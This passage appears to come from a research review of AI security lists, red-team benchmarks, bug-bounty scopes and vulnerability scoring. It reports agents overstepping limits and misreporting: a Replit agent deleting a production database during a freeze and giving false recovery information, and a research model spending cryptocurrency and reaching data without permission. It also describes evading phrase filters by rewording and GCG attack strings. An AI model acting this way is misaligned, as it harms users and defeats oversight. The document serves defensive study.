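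Sotiropoulos and colleagues use this case to illustrate Tool Misuse, while the tracker also labels it a supply-chain attack. The second label is more helpful to a tester, because a review of who could change the code might have exposed the weak token, whereas sending hostile prompts to the previous version of the extension would not have. So the list contains the right heading, but the automated tests that most people associate with red teaming would have missed the weakness.

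The Replit incident involved no attacker. A user had told the coding agent to make no changes during a code freeze, but the agent deleted the production database. It had also invented data, and it gave the user false information about whether the deleted records could be recovered. The user later recovered them. OWASP's launch post lists the case under Rogue Agents, but Excessive Agency on the LLM list fits at least as well because the agent had permission to delete a live database.

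A test for hostile prompts might have missed this, because the user was asking for ordinary work. A tester could have found the permission much more easily by checking which databases the agent's account could change. Replit later fixed that weakness directly by separating development databases from production ones. The separation works whether the agent's false statements were an attempt at concealment or just more mistakes. Calling the agent "rogue" assumes too quickly that they were concealment.

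The 2026 supply-chain case involved LiteLLM, a tool developers use to connect software to many language models. SC Media reports that the breach at Mercor, linked to compromised versions of LiteLLM, raised fears about contractors' information and the training methods of major AI laboratories. Meta paused its work with Mercor. Both the agentic list and the LLM list have a supply-chain entry that fits this case. A red team that examined Mercor's systems a week before the compromise would have found no malicious version, but it could have checked whether the company controlled its software updates and limited what a bad one could reach. Such a finding about preparedness could be more useful than knowing that the system passed a large set of test prompts.

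AI developers have also disclosed failures by their own models. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026) covers seven incidents of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI. In one, a research model spent somebody else's cryptocurrency to publish a program on a blockchain. The currency came from Sepolia, a test network where coins are not meant to have market value, so the financial loss was probably trivial, but the spending still counts as an incident because it was unauthorised. The seven also included access to non-public data.

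These cases fit the Rogue Agents category, or Identity and Privilege Abuse if the emphasis is on the resources the model used. Lists of malicious prompts are a poor test for them. A better test would give an agent a long, ordinary task, leave resources within reach that it has no permission to use, and compare its actions with its instructions.

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures concern Claude models that entered real systems during tests. A model can do that only if the test environment gives it a route to those systems, so whoever set up the environment is partly responsible. The model's conduct fits Rogue Agents or Tool Misuse, but none of the list's ten titles refers to a badly isolated test. Running a longer checklist in the same environment could have caused more incidents, and checking the network connections before the test would have been a better safeguard.

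### One event, several categories

OWASP's labels for the same case have changed considerably. Its tracker first listed EchoLeak under one threat, goal manipulation, and later under three agentic categories. A flaw in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, went from three labels to seven. The labels changed because OWASP replaced its older threat codes with the new list and applied labels more freely, not because anything new had happened in either case.

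Seven consecutive tracker entries from February to June 2025 have a total of 25 labels, an average of 3.6 each. Together they provide at least one example of each of the ten categories, even though at least six of the seven are researchers' findings. Having an example for every category is therefore a very easy standard to meet.

Multiple labels also distort counts, because adding up labels makes the Operator flaw count seven times as much as a case with one label. Giving each event a total weight of one, split equally among its labels, fixes this but assumes that every label matters equally. Choosing one main label is simpler but discards information. For AIXBT, ppcvote put privilege abuse first and goal hijack second, because the attacker began by breaking into the control panel. Both steps were necessary for the theft, and a defence against either might have stopped it.

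This helps explain why Lambros and Wilson could reproduce only 26 per cent of the labels on 46 agent incidents, since one person may label an incident by its entry point and another by the damage. Separate fields for the entry point, the agent's action and the outcome would remove much of this disagreement. They would also help testers, who need to know where an attack starts.

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a failure that belongs under Unbounded Consumption on the LLM list. No category title on the agentic list mentions cost, so a team using only that list would have to choose a category such as Tool Misuse or Cascading Failures.

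### Why selected cases cannot show completeness

OWASP uses cases to explain its categories, so it is right to choose clear ones. To measure coverage, however, a researcher would have to collect incidents without regard to the list, let reviewers answer "none of these", and count how often they did.

Even then, a handful of cases would prove little. If 31 per cent of all agent incidents fell outside the list, a random sample of eight would still have about a 5 per cent chance of containing none of them. All eight incidents could therefore fit a list that misses nearly a third of incidents, and OWASP's eight were not a random sample.

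Larger collections can have the same problem. emmanuelgjr's *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* maps each of its more than 7,000 entries to both OWASP lists and ATLAS. If every entry must be assigned to an existing category, the index cannot show that a category is missing.

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) explains how to tell AI incidents from ordinary cyber incidents, with diagnostic criteria for each layer of an AI system. But its introductory examples list EchoLeak, a flaw with no reported victims, alongside an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer. Responders might reasonably want to prepare for both, but researchers estimating harm have to separate them.

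### What is missing from reports about agents

Public accounts rarely contain enough information to establish why an agent acted as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* argues that investigators need activity logs, details of the tools an agent could use, and sometimes its written reasoning or browsing history. Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private, because it can include customers' data. But without it, an outsider may be unable to tell whether an agent deleted a database because of a planted instruction or a misunderstanding, which belong in different categories.

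Outsiders may also doubt that an incident happened as described when the model's developer is the only witness. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to China had used Claude Code for espionage. Check Point Research notes that only Anthropic's monitoring had detected the activity, and that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it included no technical traces they could check. The Mexican breach is much stronger evidence because investigators recovered a forensic record of it.

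New laws may not fill the gap. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, points out that Europe's newest reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026, is "aimed elsewhere", not at agents' permissions. The duty, part of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the security of their products. An agent that deletes an inbox using permissions its owner gave it may involve neither. Failures without an attacker could therefore remain underreported even as records of conventional attacks improve.

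### Listing threats before incidents accumulate

OWASP has a good reply to complaints about thin evidence. Agents are new, reports arrive late, and a list published only after a long record of harm would be useless to the people building agents now. It's also far easier to limit an agent's permissions during design than after hundreds of customers depend on them.

Events since December 2025 give this reply some support. The Mercor breach, the attacks on Flowise and the OpenClaw deletion all became known after OWASP published the agentic list, and they fit fairly easily under its entries on supply chains, code execution and rogue or over-privileged agents. They are better evidence than the launch examples because nobody could have used them to write the categories. But OWASP still selected them, and any software-security specialist would have predicted attacks like the first two.

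The reply works less well for the four categories that had no named example at launch. Forged messages between agents may become a serious problem once companies connect many agents, or attackers may find that stealing a password remains easier. OWASP can reasonably list the threat either way, but it should call the entry a forecast. If OWASP labelled its ten entries by grade of evidence, as MITRE does in ATLAS, a company with a small budget could start with the attacks that are already happening, and reviewers of the next edition could check which forecasts had come true.

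## Coverage studies: what red-team suites and bug-bounty rules test

Several recent studies count which kinds of attack the available tests include. Most compare the tests with published research or threats that experts have thought of, and one compares them with incident records drawn largely from the news. None uses a log of real attacks, so the resulting percentages do not give the share of real attacks that a test would catch.

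### A grid of published attacks

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) from Palo Alto Networks audited six benchmarks, public sets of test cases for comparing models. They began with 932 research papers listed in a database run by Promptfoo, the maker of the red-teaming tool. They used a language model to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks, merged duplicates to get 2,521 distinct attacks, and sorted these into a taxonomy of 507 types. The papers contained examples of 401 types. The team added the other 106 from the wider security literature and its own reasoning about what attackers could do.

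Each attack type is placed in a grid of four rows and six columns. The row shows what the attacker wants, and the column shows the kind of defence the attack gets around. For example, GCG is an algorithm that searches for a string of odd characters that makes a model comply with a forbidden request when added to it. The attacker wants harmful output, which determines the row, and the string gets past filters that look for suspicious text, which puts the attack in the "disguise" column. A similar string that made an agent delete files would belong one row down, because the grid separates harmful output from harmful action.

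The numbers in the table are attack types. "Tested" marks the cells that at least one of the three main benchmarks covers.

| Attacker's aim | Override instructions | Persuade or deceive | Disguise the text | Use images or audio | Plant instructions in outside data | Exploit model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (partly tested) | 108 (tested) | 125 (tested) | 53 (partly tested) | 0 | 13 |
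| Control of the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (tested) | 0 |
| Confidential information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (tested) | 13 |
| Disruption or cost | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, which tests whether models produce harmful content, covers the four tested cells in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which plant instructions in the data that an agent reads, cover the other two tested cells. The three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25 per cent, and three further benchmarks added none. HarmBench shares no cells with the two agent benchmarks, but the study's table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. This contradicts Iyer and colleagues' statement that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common.

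The 25 per cent figure gives every cell equal weight. Weighting cells by the number of attack types in them raises coverage to about 80 per cent, because the benchmarks test the cells that researchers write about most. Neither figure measures coverage of real attacks. About 74 per cent of the types concern getting past a model's safety training, a popular research subject, but Elzer and colleagues' decoy servers received only 19 requests for harmful content in 84 days.

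The grid's cell for stealing information through planted instructions contains no attack types, although two benchmarks test for this and EchoLeak worked this way. The team probably filed such attacks under control of the system, where it put 45 types that use planted instructions. When two people classified the same 115 attacks, they chose the same cell 86 per cent of the time. The count of covered cells can therefore change with fairly small decisions about where an attack belongs.

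The bottom row shows the clearest gap. None of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service or run up its costs, although one published attack made a model use 46 times as many tokens, the units of text providers charge for. OWASP ranks Unbounded Consumption sixth, and disruption was the most common purpose of the planted web instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected. Tests outside these six may cover this risk. The study's bibliography includes the 2026 paper *BenchOverflow*, which seems to measure something close to it, and companies may have private tests.

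The benchmarks also do not test any of the attacks in the "model internals" column. This probably matters less to a company that rents access to a model, because many of these attacks require control over how the model runs, which the company's customers do not have. Companies that run openly available models on their own machines have more reason to worry.

### Tests of agents

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 red-team studies of agents and 11 benchmarks. Sixteen of the studies attacked a single agent, and six attacked several agents working together. Most of the studies covered prompt injection, poisoned memory, malicious tools, or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Fewer looked at whether human approval stops a bad action or whether an attack persists into a later session.

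The reviewers included only studies that had released code, prompts or data, so they do not claim that the rest of the field has the same gaps. The benchmarks are not separate evidence, since 10 of the 11 come from work associated with the same studies.

Still, the gaps in coverage resemble recorded incidents. The Replit agent deleted a database during ordinary work, and the attacker who tampered with Amazon's coding extension got in through a weak access token. Most of the reviewed studies start with an attacker feeding hostile content to an agent, so a suite built from them would probably have missed both incidents.

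*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) finds a similar gap in a different set of benchmarks. It scored ten agent benchmarks on eight measures that matter to a company running agents, and six of the measures had no coverage. For example, no benchmark checked whether an agent used its tools beyond their declared scope, or how long a system took to recover after an attack. The first check would have been especially relevant to Replit.

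Even where two suites test the same thing, their scores may not be comparable. Baek and colleagues distinguish between changing a model's answer, redirecting an agent, and causing a verified change in the outside system. One study in the review counted an attack as successful if it altered the answers to a multiple-choice exam. AgentDojo checks whether the attacker achieved their goal in a simulated workplace, such as a mailbox or a bank. A report could describe both results as an "attack success rate", but a rate of 30 per cent would be much more worrying in AgentDojo than in the exam study.

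Buyers have little help choosing between red-teaming suppliers. *GreyZone* (2026) notes that most benchmarks use their own simplified tools instead of independently built applications, so the results may not carry over to real products. It also finds little evidence comparing how well complete red-teaming services find problems.

There is even less evidence that the recommended defences work. Only seven of Baek and colleagues' 22 studies tested a defence. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources in *Agents of Chaos* and identified 284 attacks and 660 pairs in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack. Nobody had evaluated 382 of those pairs (58 per cent). For the other 278, the reviewers rated protection as strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. A company that adopts a recommended safeguard for every category on a list may therefore be relying mostly on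 untested advice.

The review also contains some evidence on whether a shared vocabulary works. Two coders read the sources independently and recorded 280 and 251 attacks. Only 164 of their 367 distinct records matched, but they put 79 per cent of the matched attacks in the same class. Competent readers can therefore agree reasonably well on an attack's category and still disagree about what counts as one attack. Inconsistent naming adds to the difficulty, since Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 names.

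The lists themselves look more complete when indirect guidance counts as coverage. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) compared 16 frameworks with 193 threats to agents. With indirect guidance included, OWASP's agentic work had the highest coverage at 65.3 per cent, and ATLAS reached 52.8 per cent. OWASP gave direct and specific advice for 14.5 per cent of the threats, and ATLAS for 9.8 per cent.

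Test suites involve a similar choice. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a suite that represents 11 of 25 OWASP categories, and defines "represented" as having at least one attack per category. Many readers would assume much more thorough testing if they saw only a list of 11 ticked categories. Some tools now produce such lists automatically, including the one in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which maps its findings to OWASP and ATLAS.

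### What can produce a clean result

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) investigated which defences remove the findings in each OWASP category. The targets were four small programs that imitate a chatbot with scripted replies. The first had no defences. The second had a filter that refused any request matching one of eight patterns typical of well-known attacks. The third limited the length of replies, permitted only one model, and accepted at most five requests per second. The fourth combined the filter and the limits, required a login to reach the list of tools, and removed passwords and personal data from the text.

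An automated scanner sent each target 17 probes covering five categories of the 2025 list. It could record several findings from one probe because it tried the same attack at several addresses. Ten repetitions gave identical results, as expected from scripted targets.

| 2025 category | No defences | Phrase filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
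| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The third column matters most to anyone buying a test. The target with only usage limits had no defence against prompt injection, yet the scanner reported no successful injections because it sent requests too quickly and the target rejected many of them before the attacks could work. In a later test with different prompts, Maiorano slowed the requests to stay under the limit, and the target blocked none of them. An attacker who also sent requests slowly could easily have succeeded against an application that had just received a clean result.

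The phrase filter stopped all six injection probes in the original set, but only 4 of 20 injection prompts in a larger set. If it stops about 20 per cent of injection attempts in general, it would stop all of a random six about once in 16,000 tries. The original six were therefore much easier for the filter to catch than the larger set, probably because the filter and the probes were based on the same well-known phrases.

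Maiorano then had a language model reword each prompt in the larger set five times while keeping its purpose. The filter's block rate fell from 20 per cent to 5 per cent (5 of 100) for prompt injection, and from 25 per cent (2 of 8) to zero (0 of 40) for system prompt leakage. The filter worked by matching words, and the rewording model had instructions to avoid the original trigger words, so some fall was almost certain. The size of the fall is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval for the original 20 per cent runs from 8 to 42 per cent, and the 100 reworded prompts are variations on only 20 attacks, so they provide less information than 100 separate attacks would.

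Maiorano concludes from the lack of a fall in blocking that usage limits resist rewording. But the target with only usage limits blocked nothing before or after the rewording, so the experiment could not have shown a fall. The conclusion is still plausible, since a cap on requests applies regardless of their wording.

When Maiorano put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences, the block rates did not change. Maiorano infers that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable. This result needs even more caution because the test counted a prompt as blocked only if the reply contained a standard refusal phrase or the server returned certain error codes. If Gemini had refused in other words, the test would probably have recorded a failure to block.

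The targets were scripted and had simple defences, so the percentages are not estimates for commercial products. But the study shows that a pass mark means little unless the supplier says what produced it. A buyer should at least ask whether the test included prompts the developers had never seen, whether it ran slowly enough to avoid rate limits, and which defence stopped each attack. The last answer is often the most useful, because rewording an attack can defeat a phrase filter but not a login requirement.

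### What vendors pay outsiders to find

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, also let companies influence what gets tested. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the bounty and disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. They found no public way to report a flaw at 36 per cent of the vendors, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their policies.

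The table counts how often those policies put a problem in or out of scope.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data or functions | 19 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

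Vendors most readily accept problems that would be security flaws in any software, such as one customer being able to read another's files. They are less willing to accept problems defined by what a model says. Google explained in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argued that problems with a model are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

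Piao and colleagues compared these rules with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database that involved 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 per cent of the incidents, and misinformation another 15 per cent, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such content problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft paid considerable attention to model theft and to inputs designed to fool a model, which accounted for less than 10 per cent of incidents.

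The study matches the technical problems in the policies with two categories that together make up 29 per cent of incidents. One covers security flaws and attacks, but the other covers a system's lack of capability or robustness, which can cause harm without any attacker. Therefore, probably well under 29 per cent of incidents involved an attack on a vendor's system.

This mismatch is a weak argument for changing the bounty rules. A bounty works best when the vendor can reproduce and fix a flaw, and an offensive answer often has no single fix. The database's reliance on news reports probably also inflates the share of visible harms. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least monitor content problems through a separate channel, which seems sensible. They do not ask vendors to pay bounties for them.

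Bug-bounty rules help explain why lists, tests and records differ. OWASP includes Misinformation in its Top 10, but a researcher who reports a chatbot for inventing facts will usually earn nothing. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two companies that host bounty programmes, have added the OWASP LLM categories to the taxonomies they use for reports, so a researcher may be able to file a report under a listed category and still have the vendor decline it. If people search mainly for flaws that earn bounties, vulnerability databases will contain fewer of the excluded kinds, however often they occur.

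Policies can also lag behind research by years. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until 2023. However, a vendor may still fix AI flaws when its policy does not mention AI, as the coding-tool company Cursor did with a prompt-injection flaw.

### Is AI red teaming theatre?

The best-known charge that red teaming is theatre comes from Feffer and Sinha, who reviewed six public red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers in January 2024. The exercises covered early systems such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat. All six found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the company to withhold its model. Only three published specific examples, and descriptions of the fixes were often vague. The reviewers feared that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company announces that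 it has tested a model without saying what it found or fixed.

A company that releases a model after a red-team exercise may have fixed the serious problems, so the release alone doesn't make the exercise theatre. But outsiders had no way to tell whether the problems had been fixed, and this seems to have improved only in part. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which collected 228 red-teaming works, found that some publish their instructions in full, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and some mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

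Later papers have broadened this criticism. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that the term "security theatre" fits how AI companies acknowledge a danger and then cite red teaming as proof that they are dealing with it. This argument interprets companies' public statements and does not measure whether their testing reduced any risk. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the more practical complaint that testers focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. The attacks on exposed model servers and misconfigured cloud services support that complaint.

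*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about working practice, from interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China. Eleven said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, when serious findings are expensive to act on. One tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team broke into the sensors behind a weather-prediction system, and the team's leaders ordered it to stop.

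Some of the work closely resembled checklist testing. One expert received a list of four or five thousand sensitive words, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the aim was to be the "second least" compliant firm in the industry, which would be enough to avoid a regulator's attention. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

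Seventeen interviews cannot show how common such behaviour is, especially as more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. Many tested for forbidden content rather than security flaws. The interviews also include a failure that a checklist would have prevented, in which a manager told testers to skip attacks already documented online, assuming that engineers must have fixed them. That was poor advice, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found at Microsoft that basic techniques still work on many products.

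Feffer and Sinha's evidence also supports both sides. In every exercise, open-ended red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed suite. But testers with little time often returned to the subjects where harmful output was easiest to produce and left harder ones unexamined. A list of categories would have pushed them to spread their effort. The reviewers called the existing tests "necessary but perhaps insufficient" and proposed, as a remedy, a list of questions about who tests a system, for what, and what happens to the findings.

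The main argument for repeatable suites is that AI products change constantly, and a new model version or a rewritten instruction can bring back a flaw that developers had fixed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agentic AI, recommends automatically running tests based on the OWASP list whenever the software changes, and blocking a release if the failure rate for any type of attack rises by more than a set amount, such as 2 percentage points. It also recommends that people check 10 to 20 per cent of the automatic verdicts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also favours automation under human oversight, with records that let an auditor trace each finding to its fix.

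This use of a suite requires a much weaker claim than a certificate does, because it only compares a product with its previous version and does not need to predict what attackers will try next. But the comparison needs enough test cases. If attacks succeed 5 per cent of the time on both versions and each is tested with 100 attempts, chance alone would push the measured rate up by more than 2 points about one time in five, and the company would block a harmless release. With 2,000 attempts on each, this would happen less than once in 100 releases. A suite with a handful of prompts per category is too small for this comparison, even if it covers every item on the OWASP list.

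Maiorano's experiment includes an example of a change that such a suite could catch. The usage limits happened to hide several other weaknesses, so a company that later relaxed the limits for its paying customers would expose those weaknesses without changing the model. If the company reran its tests after relaxing the limits, it would find the weaknesses before an attacker had time to look for them.

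## Exploitation data: how older software vulnerability lists performed

Researchers who study AI tests have no broad record of which flaws attackers have used. For ordinary software, antivirus companies and governments have kept such records for years. The records are incomplete, but researchers can use them to check whether the top flaws in an official ranking are the ones attackers choose.

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 according to how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it can do. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, and updates its estimates daily.

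### Do high severity scores pick out exploited flaws?

Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, borrowed a method that medical researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer. Those researchers started with cancer patients (the cases), found similar people without cancer (the controls), and looked back at how many in each group had smoked. In Allodi and Massacci's study, the cases are software flaws that attackers exploited, and the suspected risk factor is a high CVSS score.

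*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013), an earlier version of the study, describes the data. The full population was 49,599 flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Symantec's security products had recorded attacks using 1,277 flaws. The researchers also collected 8,122 flaws with published proof-of-concept code, which shows that an attack works, and 114 flaws used in exploit kits, the packages of ready-made attacks that criminals sell to each other.

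This two-by-two table shows the counts if a company patches every flaw with a score of 6 or more. It treats every flaw missing from Symantec's records as unexploited.

| | Exploited | Not exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 6 or more (patch) | 1,005 | 26,879 |
| Score below 6 (leave) | 272 | 21,443 |

The rule selects 1,005 of the 1,277 exploited flaws, a sensitivity of 78.7 per cent. It leaves alone 21,443 of the 48,322 unexploited flaws, a specificity of 44.4 per cent. Allodi and Massacci thought a good indicator should probably exceed 90 per cent on both. A company following this rule would patch about 27 unexploited flaws for every exploited one and miss a fifth of the exploited ones.

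The score is somewhat informative, since attackers had exploited 3.6 per cent of the flaws above the cutoff and 1.3 per cent of those below it. But Symantec may not detect attacks on old or rare software, so the difference in the raw figures may partly reflect which flaws were being monitored.

Allodi and Massacci tried to reduce this problem by matching. They identified the technical characteristics of the exploited flaws using the ratings that make up a CVSS score, such as how much a flaw exposes confidential data. They then drew random samples with similar characteristics from the NVD, the proof-of-concept collection and the exploit kits, and compared how often attackers had exploited high-scoring and low-scoring flaws.

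With these samples, patching by CVSS score alone was expected to reduce risk by about 3 per cent. Taking account of proof-of-concept code or exploits sold on the black market raised the figure to as much as 60 per cent. Proof-of-concept code made a fairly small difference, while responding to black-market exploits was about as beneficial as wearing a seat belt.

In the raw data, about 76 per cent of the flaws in exploit kits appeared in Symantec's attack records, compared with 4 per cent of the other flaws that had proof-of-concept code. One likely reason is that kit sellers need attacks that work for their customers, whereas a security researcher may publish a demonstration to earn a bounty or attract clients. Lists of AI incidents may also be a poor guide to real attacks, since most of the cases in OWASP's agentic tracker are researchers' findings.

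But patching only the flaws in exploit kits would be a mistake, because they made up less than a tenth of the exploited flaws. Symantec's records also leave out direct attacks by skilled intruders on particular companies, and they show only whether attackers used a flaw, not how often. Allodi (2015) compared patching policies against real attacks and found that risk-based policies stopped most of the attacks with a small fraction of the patching work that current practice required.

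According to Allodi (2020), the 2018 payment-card rules required merchants' software to be free of flaws with a CVSS score above 4. Lowering the threshold from 6 to 4 can only add to the flaws a company must patch, so in the 2013 data the specificity of the lower threshold could be no higher than 44.4 per cent. Even if it caught all 1,277 exploited flaws and added no false alarms, attackers would have used fewer than 5 per cent of the flaws it selected. The low threshold makes sense as a cautious minimum that an auditor can easily check, but it barely helps a merchant decide what to fix first.

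### What newer exploitation data show

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared CVSS and EPSS for a hypothetical security team that could examine only 5 per cent of new flaws, chosen by scores available 30 days after publication. They then counted how many of the chosen flaws CISA added to its catalogue over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Flaws to choose from | Chosen by each method | Later listed by CISA | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
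|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 758 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

Choosing 5 per cent at random would have caught about 2 of the 40 in 2025, so CVSS did somewhat better than chance and EPSS did much better. The 2026 result is too small to reverse that conclusion. The two methods combined still missed 21 of the 40.

Much of the CVSS result depended on the rule for breaking ties. So many flaws scored 9.8 that the score alone could not determine which of them fitted within the budget. In the 2025 group, the tie-breaking rule, which favoured earlier publication, filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places. The best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised the CVSS total from 5 to 9, still well below the EPSS total. In the 2026 group, the CVSS total could have been anywhere from 1 to 5, depending on which tied flaws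 were chosen.

The comparison also left out the fastest attacks, for which a forecast made after a month comes too late. Of the flaws published in the 2025 period, CISA listed 92 before the 30-day mark, more than twice as many as it added later.

Scores can change a lot within a month of publication. One flaw was published on 19 December 2025, and a week later both the CVSS and EPSS methods selected it. By day 30, the NVD had scored it 8.8, lower than another provider's 9.9, and the CVSS method no longer selected it. Its EPSS probability had risen from 3.5 to 63.8 per cent. CISA listed the flaw in March.

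A fifth version of EPSS came out in June 2026, after the period that test covered. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing about 0.025. Empirical helped build EPSS, so independent tests are better evidence of its value, but the improvement is large. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that the organisation behind EPSS does not release the model or its data, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out why a forecast failed.

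Rating systems also disagree about which flaws are urgent. The same study compared CVSS, EPSS and two other systems on 600 Microsoft flaws, and only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four, according to *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026). Some disagreement is reasonable, because severity and likelihood are different. But a company that must choose 100 flaws to fix will get a very different list depending on the system it uses.

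CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is also incomplete. It held 1,484 flaws at the end of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries*, and 1,726 by August 2026, according to the vulnerability database GCVE. Yet Empirical Security reported evidence of exploitation activity for about 12,000 flaws every month. Most of the gap probably comes from different standards of evidence, since EPSS is trained mainly on data from sensors that detect suspicious network traffic, while CISA staff add entries by hand. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that EPSS favours flaws that sensors commonly detect, and that CISA's updates can take two or three days longer when exploitation comes to light at a weekend.

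### How the web Top 10 and the CWE Top 25 rank weaknesses

Attackers use something closer to individual flaws than to the categories on an awareness list. Two older rankings use categories. OWASP's Top 10 covers web applications, and MITRE's Top 25 ranks weakness types from the CWE catalogue.

The OWASP web list combines test results with a survey. Contributing organisations report the weaknesses they found when testing applications. For each weakness, OWASP's team calculates an incidence rate, the percentage of applications with at least one instance, so an application with 100 copies of the same mistake counts once. The team groups related weaknesses into categories and takes the eight with the highest incidence, as Kapernikov explains. The other two come from the survey, so the list can include problems that testing tools struggle to find.

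For the 2025 edition, a dozen organisations supplied data on nearly 3 million applications and 221 practitioners answered the survey, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*. Test data therefore play a much larger role than in the 2026 LLM list, where the expert vote had three quarters of the weight. But the data show which mistakes developers make without measuring which ones attackers exploit. The team also added a section, outside the top ten, on misplaced trust in AI-generated code. Tanya Janca, one of the project's leaders, said they did so without data showing that such code causes significantly more risk than code people write.

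MITRE's Top 25 began as a list based on informal feedback from experts, and since 2019 MITRE has calculated it from public vulnerability records. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* gives the formula:

score = frequency × severity × 100

Frequency is the number of flaws with a given weakness, and severity is their average CVSS score. MITRE rescales both to a range of 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values in the data. The 2025 calculation used 39,080 records.

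The formula favors frequency over severity, although it appears to treat them equally. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (Galhardo, Mell and colleagues, 2020), a study led by researchers at NIST, showed this by applying the formula to 17,308 flaws from 2019. The resulting top 20 consisted of the 20 most frequent weaknesses and included only one of the ten most severe.

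Frequency affects the score far more than severity does because it varies much more. A few weaknesses account for thousands of flaws and most account for very few, while average severity differs much less. Suppose the most common weakness has 4,000 flaws, weakness A has 1,000 with an average severity of 6, and weakness B has 50 with an average severity of 9.5. Dividing frequency by 4,000 and severity by 10 gives A a score of 0.25 × 0.6 × 100 = 15 and B a score of about 1.2, even though B's flaws are much more severe.

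Galhardo and colleagues replaced the frequency with the logarithm of its logarithm, again scaled so that the most common weakness gets 1. This shrinks the differences between common and rare weaknesses. In the example, A's frequency becomes 0.91 and B's 0.64, so A scores about 55 and B about 61. The researchers also corrected the scaling of severity, which had used the range of scores for individual flaws instead of the narrower range of average scores.

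*A Decade of Reoccurring Software Weaknesses* (Gueye, Galhardo and colleagues, 2021) repeated the criticism. MITRE acknowledged in its notes to the 2022 list that the formula "prefers frequency over severity" in practice, but the 2025 formula still multiplies the two without the logarithms.

MITRE may have been right not to rush the proposed correction, at least if the aim is to match attacks. The correction gives more weight to CVSS scores, which Allodi and Massacci had found to be poor predictors of which flaws attackers exploit. Galhardo and colleagues showed that their formula balanced frequency and severity, but they did not test whether it brought the list closer to the flaws attackers exploit.

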